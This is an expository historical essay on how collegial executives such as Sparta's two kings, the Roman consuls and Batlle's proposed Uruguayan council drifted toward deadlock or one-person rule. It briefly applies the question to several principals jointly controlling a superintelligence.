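# Collegial executives in history and their drift toward one-person rule

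## What a collegial executive is and how one can fail

A collegial executive is a supreme executive office that two or more people hold at the same time, with formally equal authority. Sparta had two kings, the Roman Republic had two consuls, and Switzerland has had a Federal Council of seven since 1848. The members command the same officials and usually the same soldiers, and when they disagree there is no higher executive to decide. Many states that tried the arrangement ended up with one person in charge, and in others the joint rulers could not agree on anything urgent.

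The members of a collegial executive are equals, while those of a cabinet usually are not. Dann (2019) contrasts presidential systems, where one person has all the executive power, with parliamentary ones, where a prime minister and ministers form a plural government. But a prime minister usually picks the ministers and can dismiss them, and their main recourse is to resign, which may bring the government down. *Collegial versus personal cabinets and governments*, an analysis of 28 democracies, found wide differences in how far one person dominates. A legislature's members are also equals, but they make general rules and can often postpone a question, whereas an executive has to make specific decisions by a deadline, such as which general to appoint or how to answer an ultimatum.

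Some political scientists reserve the term "collegial executive" for elected bodies, which excludes military juntas. The wider sense is more useful for studying how joint rule breaks down, because officers who seize power together face the same problem of sharing it with equals.

### Weber on collegiality

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of collegiality in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He described it as a way of limiting authority so that it is no longer "monocratic", his term for authority that belongs to a single person. He saw two main forms of it in history. In mutual veto, which he thought typical of Rome, several people hold the same office and each can stop the acts of the others. The Roman magistracy, he wrote, "remained an individual office merely multiplied in several copies". In joint decision, which he thought typical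 of modern times, an act is valid only if several people produce it together, by unanimity or by majority.

He argues that joint decision almost inevitably hinders clear and rapid action. He makes an exception for mutual veto, presumably because a Roman magistrate could act at once on his own authority until a colleague objected. He also argues that collegiality divides responsibility, and that in large bodies hardly any remains. But he credits it with thoroughness, because several people weigh a decision more carefully than one.

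Weber gave several reasons for setting up a collegial executive. Sometimes previously independent groups merge and each demands a seat. Sometimes a revolution has no accepted leader. Very often the motive is fear of a strong man, which is greatest among the privileged because a single ruler can appeal over their heads to everybody else. His examples include Venice and the Roman Senate. He therefore saw nothing specifically democratic about collegiality. A closed aristocracy may insist on strict equality among its members in order to keep others out.

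He also predicted that where a collegial body has executive power, its leading member tends to become pre-eminent, in substance and eventually even in form. He thought no great state could run a strong and consistent policy through a committee. His examples are the bishop, the pope and the prime minister. These are thin evidence about bodies of equals, because he lists cases where a leader emerged without counting the bodies where none did. He himself names the Swiss Federal Council as one of the most important collegial executives. Restricting the claim to "great states" may keep Switzerland from being a counterexample, but it leaves open whether the Swiss executive stayed collegial because of the country's size or the council's design.

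### Five ways for equals to decide

Suppose Anna, Bruno and Carla jointly govern a port. A hostile fleet two days away demands tribute. Anna and Carla want to pay, but Bruno wants to fight.

- Under unanimity, the port pays only if all three agree. Bruno refuses, so the money stays in the treasury and the fleet keeps coming.
- Under majority rule, Anna and Carla outvote Bruno and the port pays. Bruno now has to help carry out a decision that he thinks is a disgrace.
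- Under mutual veto, Anna can send the money on her own authority, without asking anyone. It goes unless a colleague forbids it, and Bruno does.
- Under rotation, the governors take turns in command, a month each. The fleet arrives in Bruno's month, so the port fights.
- With separate spheres, Anna runs the treasury, Bruno the garrison and Carla the courts. Anna can pay without consulting Bruno, unless he insists that tribute is a matter of defence.

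Unanimity and mutual veto have the same result here because Bruno's objection blocks the act under both. If he says nothing, the act fails under unanimity but goes ahead under mutual veto. The Romans called a magistrate's power to block an equal *intercessio*, and "collegial veto" is a convenient English name for it.

Actual offices mix these rules. A council may vote by majority while its chair rotates every year, and the Roman consuls combined the veto with a division of territory. Weber also noticed that equals with overlapping powers and no voting rule need to settle clashes some other way, by drawing lots, taking turns, consulting an oracle, or having an outside agency step in.

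### Deadlock, usurpation and drift

Deadlock means that the members cannot reach a decision that the office needs to make. The three are deadlocked if they are still arguing when the fleet sails into the harbour and have prepared neither the tribute nor the garrison. A failed vote alone is not deadlock, because the arrangement is working if Bruno blocks a foolish plan.

Usurpation means that one member, or an outsider, takes the group's power, for example if Bruno arrests his colleagues. Drift is the slow version, and the group keeps its outward forms. Bruno might fill the garrison with officers who owe him their careers. The three governors still meet every week, but after a few years nobody votes against him. He has used the power of appointment, which is control over who fills the posts below, and so over who owes loyalty to whom.

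A rule that makes one of these failures less likely can make another more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each governor independently backs a necessary measure 80 per cent of the time. When one governor proposes something dangerous, such as giving himself sole command of the garrison for life, each of the others wrongly consents 20 per cent of the time.

| Members and rule | Necessary measure fails | Power grab passes |
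|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimity | 49% | 4% |
| Three, majority | 10% | 36% |
| Nine, unanimity | 87% | almost never |
| Nine, majority | 2% | 6% |

In a three-member executive, requiring unanimity stops nearly every grab for power but also blocks about half of the necessary business. Majority rule gets the business done but lets through a third of the grabs, because the plotter needs only one accomplice. Nine members voting by majority seem to avoid this trade-off, provided they judge independently. If five of the nine follow the same patron, the plotter has to persuade only that patron.

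The table is correct only if everybody obeys the rule, and Bruno might not, because he controls the garrison. Deadlock can also lead to usurpation. After a third crisis in which they fail to act, the governors may well agree that one of them should act alone next time, and whoever holds that emergency power has a reason to claim that there is an emergency.

### Hamilton against plurality

The best-known attack on the collegial executive is *The Federalist 70* (Hamilton, 1788), published in March 1788 while New York was deciding whether to ratify the proposed Constitution of the United States. Hamilton defended the plan for a single president, arguing that good government needs "energy" in the executive and that the first ingredient of energy is unity. He argued that one man can decide, act, keep a secret and move quickly, and that each additional person weakens those qualities.

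Hamilton's sharpest argument is about how people disagree. They often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, and if they were consulted and disapproved, they feel bound in honour to make it fail. He was willing to tolerate this in a legislature, because delay there often improves a law and the losing side has to submit once the law passes. In an executive, he thought, the quarrel would continue from the first step of a measure to the last, which could be fatal in war. It might also split the whole country into factions, each following a different magistrate.

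The objection about responsibility applies even to an executive that acts quickly. When several people share an office, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. Hamilton's example came from his home state of New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, and the council blamed his nominations.

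Hamilton then argued that a small board is more dangerous than one man, contrary to the usual view that power is safer in several hands. He reasoned that a clever leader can unite the board's members, giving them more combined influence than any one of them could have, while a lone ruler attracts everyone's suspicion. His evidence was the decemvirs, a board of ten who ruled Rome for a time in the fifth century BC and refused to give up power. This danger differs from usurpation by a colleague because the decemvirs abused their office together, and the power to veto one another would not have stopped them when all ten were willing.

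Hamilton relied little on history. He conceded that the experience of other nations "will afford little instruction on this head". He noted that the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, tried two chief magistrates and abolished one. Roman history, he said, has many instances of harm from quarrels between consuls and none of any particular benefit from having two. He was astonished that the quarrels were not more frequent or more deadly, and he offered two explanations. The consuls usually came from the patrician order and had to defend its privileges against the plebeians, and later they divided the work by lot, with one staying in Rome while the other took a distant command. He then set aside "the dim light of historical research" and argued from reason.

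Hamilton's explanation of why the consuls got along is more useful than his verdict. If a shared interest and separate spheres kept them from fighting each other, then a plural executive can work under some conditions, and the interesting task is to find them. Hamilton thought that hardly anyone would propose fully equal magistrates, and his actual opponents wanted an executive council to control a single governor or president. His essay is a campaign document about councils, but it also contains the strongest short case against collegial rule.

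### Batlle against the single president

José Batlle y Ordóñez had been the kind of executive Hamilton wanted. He was president of Uruguay from 1903 to 1907 and again from 1911 to 1915, and in his second term he proposed to abolish the presidency and replace it with a plural executive on the Swiss model. Alisky's *El rechazo del sistema de presidencia pluralista por los partidos políticos uruguayos* dates the plan to 4 March 1913, when Batlle wrote in the newspaper *El Día* that the gravest problem in the country's political history was the tendency of presidents to become dictators.

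Chasquetti's *Tres experimentos constitucionales* describes a version in which a board of nine would replace the president. Parliament would choose two members and the voters the other seven, with one seat coming up each year. The board was meant to keep the country from depending on one person's character. Batlle argued in a 1916 column that, under the constitution of 1830, bad luck could at any time bring in a president with bad intentions, who would have enough legal power to sweep the other institutions aside.

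He relied on history more than Hamilton did, though mostly on his own country's. Chasquetti counts 23 holders of the presidency in Uruguay's first forty years, only eight of whom had reached it by constitutional election, and the legislature was shut for about a quarter of that time. Vanger (2010), in *Uruguay's José Batlle y Ordoñez*, remarks that every Uruguayan over thirteen had lived under a dictator. But the early figures show presidents falling to revolts at least as much as presidents becoming tyrants. A good part of the violence arose because the president appointed the chiefs of the departments, who controlled the elections, so a party that held the presidency could shut its rival out indefinitely. When President Lorenzo Batlle, José's father, gave these posts only to trusted men in 1868, the excluded party went to war. A nine-man executive drawn from one party could have used the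 power of appointment in the same way.

Batlle's foreign evidence came mainly from Switzerland, which he had studied while living in Europe between his terms. In *La Constitución de 1918*, Collazo (2018) reports other scholars' view that Batlle's notes on reform also appealed to the classical republics, Greek democracy and the Jacobin period of the French Revolution. One working council in a country with very different habits was weak evidence against Weber's or Hamilton's doubts, and the Jacobin period was a poor example to use in arguing that collegial rule is safe.

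Batlle's opponents suspected a trick. With one seat a year at stake, they would have to win at least four elections in a row to gain a majority, and newspapers compared the plan to the three-decade rule of Porfirio Díaz in Mexico. Their suspicion of his motives had some basis, since Vanger reports that Batlle expected his own Colorado Party to control the board for some years and protect his social reforms from the next president's whims. Their fear that the board would hide a dictatorship is close to Hamilton's fear of a united board. Opponents of the plan won the 1916 election for the constitutional convention, and the compromise that followed kept a president alongside a nine-member council.

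Hamilton and Batlle both wanted an executive that could not escape control, but they disagreed about what controls one. Hamilton assumed that the public could identify a bad president and that institutions could then remove him. Under those conditions, having one person to blame is an advantage. Batlle came from a country where the president's appointees had run the elections, so knowing whom to blame was of little use. Whether one ruler is easier to restrain than nine seems to depend heavily on what people and institutions outside the office can do. Neither man tested his claim by comparing plural executives with single ones across many states. The argument continues in *Checking Executive Personalism* (Altman, 2020), which presents collegial executives as a long-established alternative to today's "cult-of-personality" governments.

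### Why the question has returned, and what to ask of each case

The question now also arises about artificial intelligence. A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Suppose its makers got it to obey several principals of equal standing, meaning the people or bodies whose orders they built it to follow. Those principals would be an unusually powerful collegial executive, whatever they called themselves. Weber observed that commanding large numbers of people normally requires a staff, and that obedience always involves some minimum of willingness. Kings and consuls needed officers, who could refuse their orders. The joint commanders of an obedient superintelligence might need very few such people, and a member who gained sole control of it might have nobody left to fear. This is why there is interest in proposals for joint control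 and in how earlier groups of equals fared.

Six questions help compare collegial executives as different as Sparta's and Switzerland's. The first is who chose the members, because people who owe their seats to one colleague are unlikely to resist him. The second is how the members made decisions, both under the formal rules and in practice on important matters. The third is who held the armed force, and whether the soldiers answered to the group or to one member. The fourth is who could punish a member. A court, assembly or army that can remove a rule-breaker is an outside enforcer, and without one the members have only each other to rely on. The fifth is how long the arrangement lasted, counting only the years in which the members shared power, even if the title survived longer. The sixth is how it ended, whether through deadlock, usurpation, drift, foreign conquest or a lawful decision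 to replace it.

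## Sparta's two kings

For several centuries, until the 220s BC, Sparta had two kings at once, one from the Agiad family and one from the Eurypontid family. Each normally inherited his throne and kept it for life, so neither owed his position to the other. The kings commanded the army, but every year the citizens elected five officials, the ephors, who could put a king on trial.

### Legends and later evidence

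The Spartans traced their dual kingship to a pair of twins. In the story Herodotus retells in *The Histories*, King Aristodemus died soon after his wife bore identical sons. Custom gave the throne to the elder, but the mother wanted both to reign and pretended not to know which son was older. The oracle at Delphi told the Spartans to make both boys kings and to honour the elder more. The Spartans identified the elder by watching which baby the mother always washed and fed first. The brothers feuded all their lives, and so did their descendants.

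This is legend, and Herodotus noted that no other Greeks told it. Modern explanations of the origin are largely guesswork. Marshall Sahlins, in *Twin-born with greatness*, relates the two kings to Greek myths about royal twins, while *A political economy perspective of the constitution of ancient Sparta* (2024) interprets the dual kingship as a bargain that kept the elite from fighting among themselves. A bargain would fit Weber's remark that when groups merge, each demands a seat, but no record of such a bargain survives.

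Ancient writers credited much of the rest of the system to a lawgiver called Lycurgus, who may never have existed. Scholars have reconstructed his reforms largely from late-Classical and Roman sources, as Dennie points out in *Creating Legitimacy*. The Spartan poet Tyrtaeus, writing in the seventh century BC, suggests that civil strife continued after the reforms had supposedly ended it.

The evidence is better from the late sixth century BC onward, though never neutral. Herodotus wrote some sixty years after the quarrels described below. The fullest account of the last kings is in Plutarch's *Life of Agis* and *Life of Cleomenes*. Plutarch wrote more than three centuries after the events and drew partly on Phylarchus, a historian who admired Cleomenes III.

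### Kings and ephors

According to Herodotus, the kings could make war on any country they chose, and a Spartan who obstructed them fell under a curse. They were the first to march out and the last to return, and a hundred picked men guarded them. At home they held two priesthoods of Zeus and chose the envoys who consulted Delphi. Their work as judges was minor, mostly deciding who should marry an unbetrothed heiress and settling cases about public roads. They also sat on a council with 28 elders, where they had two of the thirty votes. Herodotus mentions no rule for settling a disagreement between the two kings.

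The Athenian soldier and writer Xenophon, in *Constitution of the Lacedaimonians*, describes how the ephors kept the kings in check. Everyone except the ephors stood when a king entered. Every month, the king swore to reign according to the established laws, and the ephors swore on the city's behalf, "While you abide by your oath, we will keep the kingship unshaken." A king who broke the laws therefore lost his claim to the ephors' support.

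On campaign the king had more freedom. Xenophon explains that the senior officers ate with him so that he could consult them, and that three citizens managed the supplies so that he could concentrate on the war. Two ephors went along to watch how everyone behaved, but they interfered only if the king asked.

In *Politics*, Aristotle complained that very poor men often became ephors and took bribes, and that the ephors' power was so nearly tyrannical that even kings had to court them. He still thought the office held the state together. He argued that a constitution lasts if every part of the state wants it to, and that in Sparta the kings had their honours, the nobles had the council of elders, and any citizen could become an ephor.

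The power of the ephors seems to have grown over time. The historian Roger Brock, in *How does Herodotus characterise Sparta’s unique constitution and its two kings?*, finds hints of this in Herodotus. In the sixth century, apparently neither the ephors nor the elders could force King Anaxandridas to change his marriage arrangements. But in 479 BC the ephors negotiated with Athens and sent out the army that fought the Persians at Plataea, despite the kings' supposed right to decide on war. Xenophon's belief that the Spartans had never altered their constitution is therefore hard to accept.

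Citizens formed the core of the army, so a king who wanted to turn it against the ephors would have had to persuade soldiers to attack officials they had elected. This was probably a better safeguard than the oaths, but it depended on Sparta having plenty of citizens.

### One army with two commanders

Around 506 BC the Agiad king, Cleomenes I, assembled an army from all over the Peloponnese without announcing its purpose. The Athenians had recently forced him and his Athenian ally Isagoras off the Acropolis. Cleomenes wanted revenge and meant to make Isagoras ruler of Athens. The other king, Demaratus, shared the command.

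According to Herodotus, Cleomenes marched into Eleusis, in Athenian territory, while the Boeotians and Chalcidians attacked from other directions by agreement with him. The Athenians decided to face the Peloponnesians first. Just before the battle, the Corinthians concluded that they were in the wrong and went home. Demaratus then left too, although he had not quarrelled with Cleomenes before. When the remaining allies saw that the kings disagreed and the Corinthians had gone, they also left, which ended the invasion.

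Afterwards the Spartans made a law that only one king could go out with an army. Until then both had usually gone.

The double command was probably not the only cause of the failure, since the Corinthians left before Demaratus did. But the two commanders were equal and had no rule for settling their differences, so either could wreck a campaign by leaving, and the allies could not tell whose orders to follow. The new law removed that danger without abolishing either throne. Rome later kept both consuls in the field and often gave them separate theatres of war.

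The law left the king in the field without an equal who could veto his decisions, as Demaratus had in effect done at Eleusis. Anyone who wanted to restrain him had to rely on the ephors, usually after he got home. When Cleomenes returned from a later war against Argos, his enemies took him before the ephors and accused him of accepting a bribe to spare the city. He replied that the omens had been against an attack, and the Spartans acquitted him.

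### A king removed through Delphi

The kings quarrelled again in about 491 BC. The island of Aegina had submitted to King Darius of Persia, and Athens complained to Sparta. Cleomenes crossed to the island to arrest the men most responsible. An Aeginetan named Crius refused to let him take anyone, arguing that Cleomenes lacked the Spartans' authority, since he would otherwise have come with the other king. Herodotus says that Crius got this argument from a letter by Demaratus, who was meanwhile disparaging Cleomenes in Sparta.

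Cleomenes made a deal with Leotychidas, a relative of Demaratus who held a grudge because Demaratus had once stolen his bride. Leotychidas would get the Eurypontid throne and in return would go with Cleomenes to Aegina. Leotychidas swore that Demaratus was not the son of the previous king, Ariston, and so had no right to reign. His witnesses were former ephors who had been sitting with Ariston when a servant announced the birth, and had heard him count the months on his fingers and swear that the child could not be his.

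The Spartans could not agree and referred the question to Delphi. Cleomenes had already won over an influential Delphian named Cobon, who persuaded the priestess to rule against Demaratus. Demaratus lost the throne and eventually fled to Darius, who gave him land and cities. Cleomenes returned to Aegina with his new colleague, and this time the islanders gave up ten hostages without resisting.

Cleomenes left the dual kingship in place. Custom reserved the second throne for a Eurypontid, so instead of taking it himself, he found one who would owe him the crown. A Spartan king was usually protected from his colleague because neither had a say in who held the other throne. Cleomenes got around this by corrupting the Delphic oracle, which had been asked to judge the dispute.

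When the plot came to light, the Delphians banished Cobon and dismissed the priestess. Cleomenes fled and began uniting the Arcadians, Sparta's neighbours, against Sparta. The frightened Spartans took him back as king. According to Herodotus, he soon went mad and killed himself while his relatives had him in the stocks. A Spartan court later banished Leotychidas for taking a bribe on campaign, but Demaratus never got his throne back.

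Some of this may be gossip. Herodotus gives four explanations for Cleomenes' madness, including a taste for undiluted wine that he supposedly picked up from Scythian visitors. Herodotus himself favors the view that the madness was punishment for what Cleomenes did to Demaratus. It is much easier to believe that the two kings were bitter enemies than that any particular bribe was paid.

### Did the quarrels keep Sparta safe?

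While criticising hereditary kingship, Aristotle reports a belief that disputes between the kings helped to preserve the state. He says the lawgiver did not trust the kings to be good men, which is also why the Spartans sent personal enemies on the same embassy.

What happened at Eleusis is good evidence for the belief, because Cleomenes was using Sparta's army for a private purpose and his colleague's departure helped to stop him. But the two kings' quarrel over Aegina is evidence against it. While Persia was threatening Greece, the quarrel allowed Aegina, which had submitted to Darius, to defy Sparta. It also drove Cleomenes' colleague to the Persian court and led Cleomenes to stir up Sparta's neighbours.

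The belief also implies that kings who agreed would be dangerous, and this happened in the 240s BC. By then, Plutarch says, no more than 700 of the old Spartan families were left, and perhaps 100 of them owned land. He blames an ephor named Epitadeus, who had quarrelled with his son and got a law passed that let a man leave his estate to anyone. That story may be invented, but the loss of land did reduce the number of citizens. Aristotle explains that each citizen had to contribute food to the common meals, and those who could not do so lost their citizenship. As estates passed into fewer hands, Sparta had fewer citizen soldiers.

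Agis IV, the young Eurypontid king, proposed to cancel debts and divide up the land. The Agiad king, Leonidas II, worked against him, and the elders rejected the plan by one vote. In an old ritual, the ephors watched the sky every ninth year on a clear, moonless night. A shooting star meant that the kings had offended the gods, and the ephors suspended them until an oracle cleared them. Lysander, an ephor allied with Agis, then announced that he had seen one. He also prosecuted Leonidas for having children with a foreign woman, and Leonidas's son-in-law Cleombrotus took the throne. Once again, one side in a dispute had replaced a king with a friendlier member of his own family.

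The next year's ephors opposed the reform and prosecuted Lysander. He told the two kings that they could ignore them, arguing that ephors had power only when the kings disagreed, because their job was to support whichever king gave the better advice. Lysander was trying to escape a trial, so his argument is poor evidence about Spartan law, but in practice he was right. Agis and Cleombrotus went into the marketplace with their friends, removed the ephors, named new ones and armed a large body of young men, and nobody stopped them. Hamilton's warning about a united board fits this case well, although Agis wanted reform and had nobody killed.

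The kings' quarrels protected the ephors, who in turn restrained the kings. But these quarrels kept the state safe only when somebody could settle them peacefully, and by Agis's reign nobody could. One of the new ephors, Agis's uncle Agesilaus, had large debts and much land. He had debts cancelled first and then kept delaying the division of the land, so the poor turned against the reformers while Agis was away on campaign. Leonidas's supporters brought him back from exile. He replaced the ephors with his own, who had Agis strangled in prison while Leonidas's mercenaries surrounded the building. Plutarch calls Agis the first king whom the ephors put to death.

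### Cleomenes III and the end of the two houses

Cleomenes III, the son of Leonidas, inherited the Agiad throne in 235 BC. In Plutarch's account he was king in name only and the ephors had all the power. The other throne had no effective occupant, because Agis's brother Archidamus, whom Plutarch considers its rightful holder, had fled. Cleomenes invited him back because he thought two kings could balance the ephors. The men who had killed Agis feared revenge and murdered Archidamus soon after he arrived. Phylarchus thought Cleomenes had opposed the murder, but Plutarch allows that he may have let it happen.

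Cleomenes then planned to get rid of the ephors. He bribed them to send him on campaign against the Achaean League, and his victories made him popular. In 227 BC he took the citizens most likely to resist and marched them up and down Arcadia until they begged to rest. He left them there and returned to Sparta with his mercenaries. His men burst in on the ephors at supper and killed four of the five, along with about ten people who tried to help them. The fifth survived by hiding in a temple.

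The next day Cleomenes banished eighty citizens and removed all but one of the ephors' chairs, which he kept for himself. He told the assembly that the ephors had begun as deputies whom the kings appointed during a long war, and had gradually taken power that was not theirs. This account served his interests, since he had just killed the ephors, and it contradicts the tradition in Herodotus that Lycurgus created the office.

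Cleomenes III carried out the reform that Agis IV had been killed for attempting. He and his friends gave up their property, the rest of the citizens did the same, and he divided the land. He admitted free men from the surrounding towns to citizenship, which let him raise 4,000 heavy infantry, and he armed them with long pikes. These soldiers owed their farms, and many of them their citizenship, to one king.

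Cleomenes put his own brother Eucleidas on the second throne. Plutarch says that Cleomenes wanted to make absolute power sound less offensive, and that this was the only time Sparta had two kings from the same house. The executive was still collegial in form, but the second king could hardly check the first.

The new regime lasted five years. In 222 BC Antigonus, king of Macedon, defeated the Spartans at Sellasia. Eucleidas died there, and Plutarch reports that all but 200 of 6,000 Spartans fell. Cleomenes advised the citizens to admit Antigonus and escaped to Egypt. The Spartans had no king for about three years, then restored the dual kingship with an Agiad boy, Agesipolis III, and a colleague named Lycurgus. Sparta had ephors again by then, but in 215 BC, according to Greek Reporter's *Spartan Diarchy* (2025), Lycurgus deposed Agesipolis and ruled alone.

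## The two consuls of the Roman Republic

Each year the citizens of the Roman Republic elected two consuls, who jointly held the highest regular office in the state. Unlike Sparta's kings, they served for only twelve months and came from no royal house. Pairs of consuls governed Rome while it conquered Italy and much of the Mediterranean. Hamilton's case against plural executives would lead one to expect a far worse record in war. In the first century BC the system gave way to generals who fought one another for control of the state.

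### Two men with the powers of a king

Polybius, a Greek historian who lived in Rome in the second century BC, wrote in *The Histories* that anyone who looked only at the consuls would take Rome for a monarchy. Each consul had the full powers of the office. All other magistrates had to obey the consuls except the tribunes, whom the common people elected as their protectors and who could veto most public acts. The consuls consulted the Senate, a council of mostly former magistrates, and put laws before the people. On campaign they could levy soldiers, appoint officers, punish anyone under their command and spend whatever public money they thought necessary.

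The assembly that elected the consuls gave the rich much more voting weight than the poor, and most winners came from a fairly small group of families, but neither consul normally owed his seat to the other. In Rome, either consul could veto his colleague's actions but could not give him orders. They took turns holding precedence, switching each month. The consul whose turn it was usually led public business, and twelve attendants walked in front of him carrying the fasces, which were bundles of rods.

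For most of the Republic, the consuls spent too little time together to quarrel much. Pina Polo, in *The Consul at Rome*, finds that between the fourth and second centuries BC they generally spent most of their year away from the city, each commanding an army in his own *provincia*. This word first meant a task, such as a particular war, and later a territory. Drogula (2015), in *Commanders & Command in the Roman Republic and Early Empire*, argues that all commanders had the same kind of authority, so these assignments were the main way to settle whose orders applied where. A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (BMCR, 2016) praises his account of how the assignments prevented conflict, but thinks he goes too far in rejecting formal differences of rank. On either view, Weber's mutual veto describes the consuls better when they were in Rome than when they were at war.

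Sometimes both consuls had to fight in the same place. Vervaet, in *The High Command in the Roman Republic*, argues that the Romans had a consistent principle for deciding who was in charge. Commanders of equal rank took turns, usually by the day, unless one agreed to defer to a colleague who was older or more distinguished, or who had been consul before. Nathan Rosenstein, who reviewed the book for the journal *sehepunkte* (2015), thought that family and prestige overrode the rules so often that the rules were closer to guidelines.

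Roman law limited how often a man could be consul. According to Roman tradition, a law of 342 BC required ten years between one consulship and the next. The Romans set the rule aside in emergencies, and in about 151 BC they banned second consulships altogether. The ten-year interval returned in 81 BC.

A consul was also almost impossible to prosecute until his year ended. According to Polybius, consuls had to account for their actions to the people when they left office, and only the people could try capital charges. In Livy's *History of Rome*, Lucius Aemilius Paullus barely escapes conviction after his first consulship, in a trial that ruins his colleague. When he becomes consul again, he says that if things go wrong he would rather face the enemy's weapons than another verdict of angry citizens. Livy probably made up the wording, but the fear is believable.

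### The dispute about the years before 367 BC

In the traditional story, the Romans expelled their last king in 509 BC and gave his power to two consuls. Livy tells it this way, but he wrote nearly five centuries later. The same tradition says that in many of the years between 444 and 367 BC, the Romans elected boards of three or more "military tribunes with consular power" instead of consuls.

Drogula rejects most of the traditional picture. He thinks early Roman aristocrats mostly fought private wars with men from their own clans and tribes, and that the state brought these commanders under control only gradually. In his view, a law of 367 BC, traditionally credited with opening the consulship to plebeians, limited the annual commanders to three, all called praetors. The BMCR reviewer replies that the evidence is too thin for firm conclusions. The title "consul" first appears in surviving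 inscriptions from about 264 BC, but its absence before then proves little, because no surviving inscription from before the third century mentions any other Roman office either.

Pina Polo begins his study in 367 BC, which he describes as the generally accepted, though debated, start of the consulship as the supreme magistracy. Counting from that date is safer and still gives the two-man office about three centuries. It also weakens Hamilton's suggestion that patrician solidarity kept the consuls from quarrelling, since after 367 one of the two was very often a plebeian.

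### A dictator for six months

The Romans knew that two equal commanders could be dangerous in an emergency, so a consul, normally at the Senate's request, could name one man as dictator. The dictator had no equal, and the consuls had to obey him. He had twenty-four attendants with fasces, as many as both consuls together, and a deputy called the master of the horse.

A dictator could serve for at most six months and was supposed to resign as soon as he finished his assigned task. The task was often a war but could be minor. Livy reports that late in 217 BC neither consul wanted to leave the army to hold elections in Rome, so they named a dictator to do it. He resigned after four days, after priests found a religious fault in his appointment. Even a dictator at war faced some restrictions. Plutarch's *Life of Fabius Maximus* mentions an old law that forbade the dictator to ride a horse on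 campaign, so Fabius had to ask the Senate for permission.

These limits worked for a long time. The Romans named dozens of dictators before 202 BC, and there is no reliable record of one who refused to leave office. A dictator did not appoint himself, and his six-month term was about long enough for one season of fighting. His soldiers were citizens who expected to go home afterwards. The dictatorship was therefore safe for much the same reasons as the consulship, and it could not be expected to survive if those conditions changed.

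### Fabius, Minucius and the divided army

In 217 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal, who had invaded Italy, destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene and killed one of the consuls. A consul normally named the dictator, but the surviving consul was out of reach, so the people elected Quintus Fabius Maximus. Livy thought this made Fabius only an acting dictator, and suspected that Fabius's descendants had upgraded his title to dictator in an inscription.

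Fabius refused to fight a battle. He followed Hannibal along the hills and picked off his foragers, while Hannibal burned farms in full view of the Roman army. When Fabius went to Rome on religious business, his master of the horse, Marcus Minucius, attacked against his orders and reported a great victory. A tribune then accused Fabius of dragging out the war to remain sole magistrate, and proposed to make Minucius his equal. The assembly agreed, even though the Romans had appointed Fabius alone to avoid a divided command.

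In Livy's account, Minucius proposed that he and Fabius alternate in supreme command, for a day or longer at a time. Fabius refused but offered to split the army, as consuls did. According to Plutarch, Fabius preferred sole command of part of the army to command of the whole in turn. Each man took two legions, and Minucius set up a separate camp.

Hannibal learned of the quarrel from deserters. He hid 5,000 men in hollows and caves near a low hill between his camp and Minucius's, then sent a small force to occupy the hill where everyone could see it. Minucius attacked with his whole force, and the hidden troops struck his legions from both sides and behind. Fabius brought up his own half of the army in good order, and Hannibal withdrew. Minucius then led his men to Fabius's camp, called him "Father" and gave up his equal powers.

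Fabius was right to distinguish alternating command from dividing the army. If commanders alternate daily, the one who wants to fight can start a battle on his day, even if the other wants to wait. Rotation therefore favours whichever commander is readier to do something irreversible, whereas a veto favours the one who wants to do nothing. Dividing the army favoured neither man. It limited what Minucius could lose to half the force, but made each half easier to defeat.

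The story is suspiciously flattering to Fabius. Equal commanders also did not always behave like this. That autumn the consuls Servilius and Atilius took over the two armies. Livy says that they followed Fabius's plan in perfect harmony, and that Hannibal ran so short of food that he considered retreating to Gaul. Because the consuls agreed about strategy, it hardly mattered that neither could overrule the other.

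### Who was to blame for Cannae?

The consuls of 216 BC were Paullus and Gaius Terentius Varro. Livy describes Varro as a butcher's son and a demagogue who promised to finish the war on the day he saw the enemy. According to Livy, the nobles pushed Paullus into standing for election so that somebody would oppose Varro. The two consuls combined their armies against Hannibal and commanded on alternate days.

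On one of his days in command, Paullus stopped the troops from pursuing some beaten foragers because he feared an ambush. Varro complained that he had thrown away the chance to end the war. The army later followed Hannibal to Cannae, in open country that suited the Carthaginian cavalry. Hannibal offered battle and then sent horsemen to harass Romans who were fetching water. Livy says the Romans would have crossed the river to fight at once if Paullus had not been in command that day. The next day Varro gave the signal for battle without consulting Paullus, who disapproved but followed because he was bound to support his colleague.

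Hannibal let the Roman infantry push back the centre of his line, then closed in on them from both sides while his cavalry attacked from the rear. Livy puts the Roman and allied dead at 45,500 infantry and 2,700 cavalry. Paullus died in the battle, and Varro escaped with about fifty horsemen.

There are good reasons to doubt that Varro was to blame for the disaster at Cannae. Consuls usually took two legions each, but that year the Romans raised far more men. According to some of Livy's sources, the camp held eight legions and 87,200 men. Rome would hardly have raised so many soldiers, all of whom it had to feed, if it meant to avoid battle. The historian Appian writes in *Hannibalic War* that the Romans begged both consuls to end the war by fighting, and War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, treats the election of the two men as a return to seeking battle. Even in Livy's version,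 almost everyone at the council of war supported Varro's proposal to follow Hannibal, and only Servilius sided with Paullus.

Polybius, one of the main early sources, also had reason to favor Paullus. He was a close friend of Scipio Aemilianus, as *Polybius on the Consuls* notes, and Scipio was Paullus's grandson. *The Death of Aemilius Paullus at Cannae* accepts that Polybius is usually accurate but argues that he exaggerated Paullus's merits, and that historians should reject his account of what Paullus did in the battle. Varro was convenient to blame because he had no famous family to defend him.

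The History Herald's *Hannibal and the Punic Wars*, a popular account, suggests that Paullus commanded at Cannae, partly because the Romans later trusted Varro with more troops. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The Romans may have needed every experienced officer they had left, and a public quarrel over blame would have been dangerous with Hannibal still in Italy. When Varro came home, crowds met him and the Romans formally thanked him for not having despaired of the Republic.

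If the Senate and both consuls wanted a battle, the alternating command did not cause the defeat at Cannae, and the battle is much weaker evidence against joint rule than it first appears. A single general with the same orders might well have led the army into the same trap. But because command alternated, a consul who thought a battle was a mistake could not prevent it on days when his colleague commanded.

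### Commands without a colleague

Rome survived Hannibal partly by keeping experienced generals in the field. Polybius notes that the Senate could replace a commander when his year ended or leave him in charge. A former consul who kept his command this way was called a proconsul. The practice was older than the war with Hannibal, but it became routine as Rome acquired provinces overseas, because changing generals every year made little sense when the fighting was as far away as Spain.

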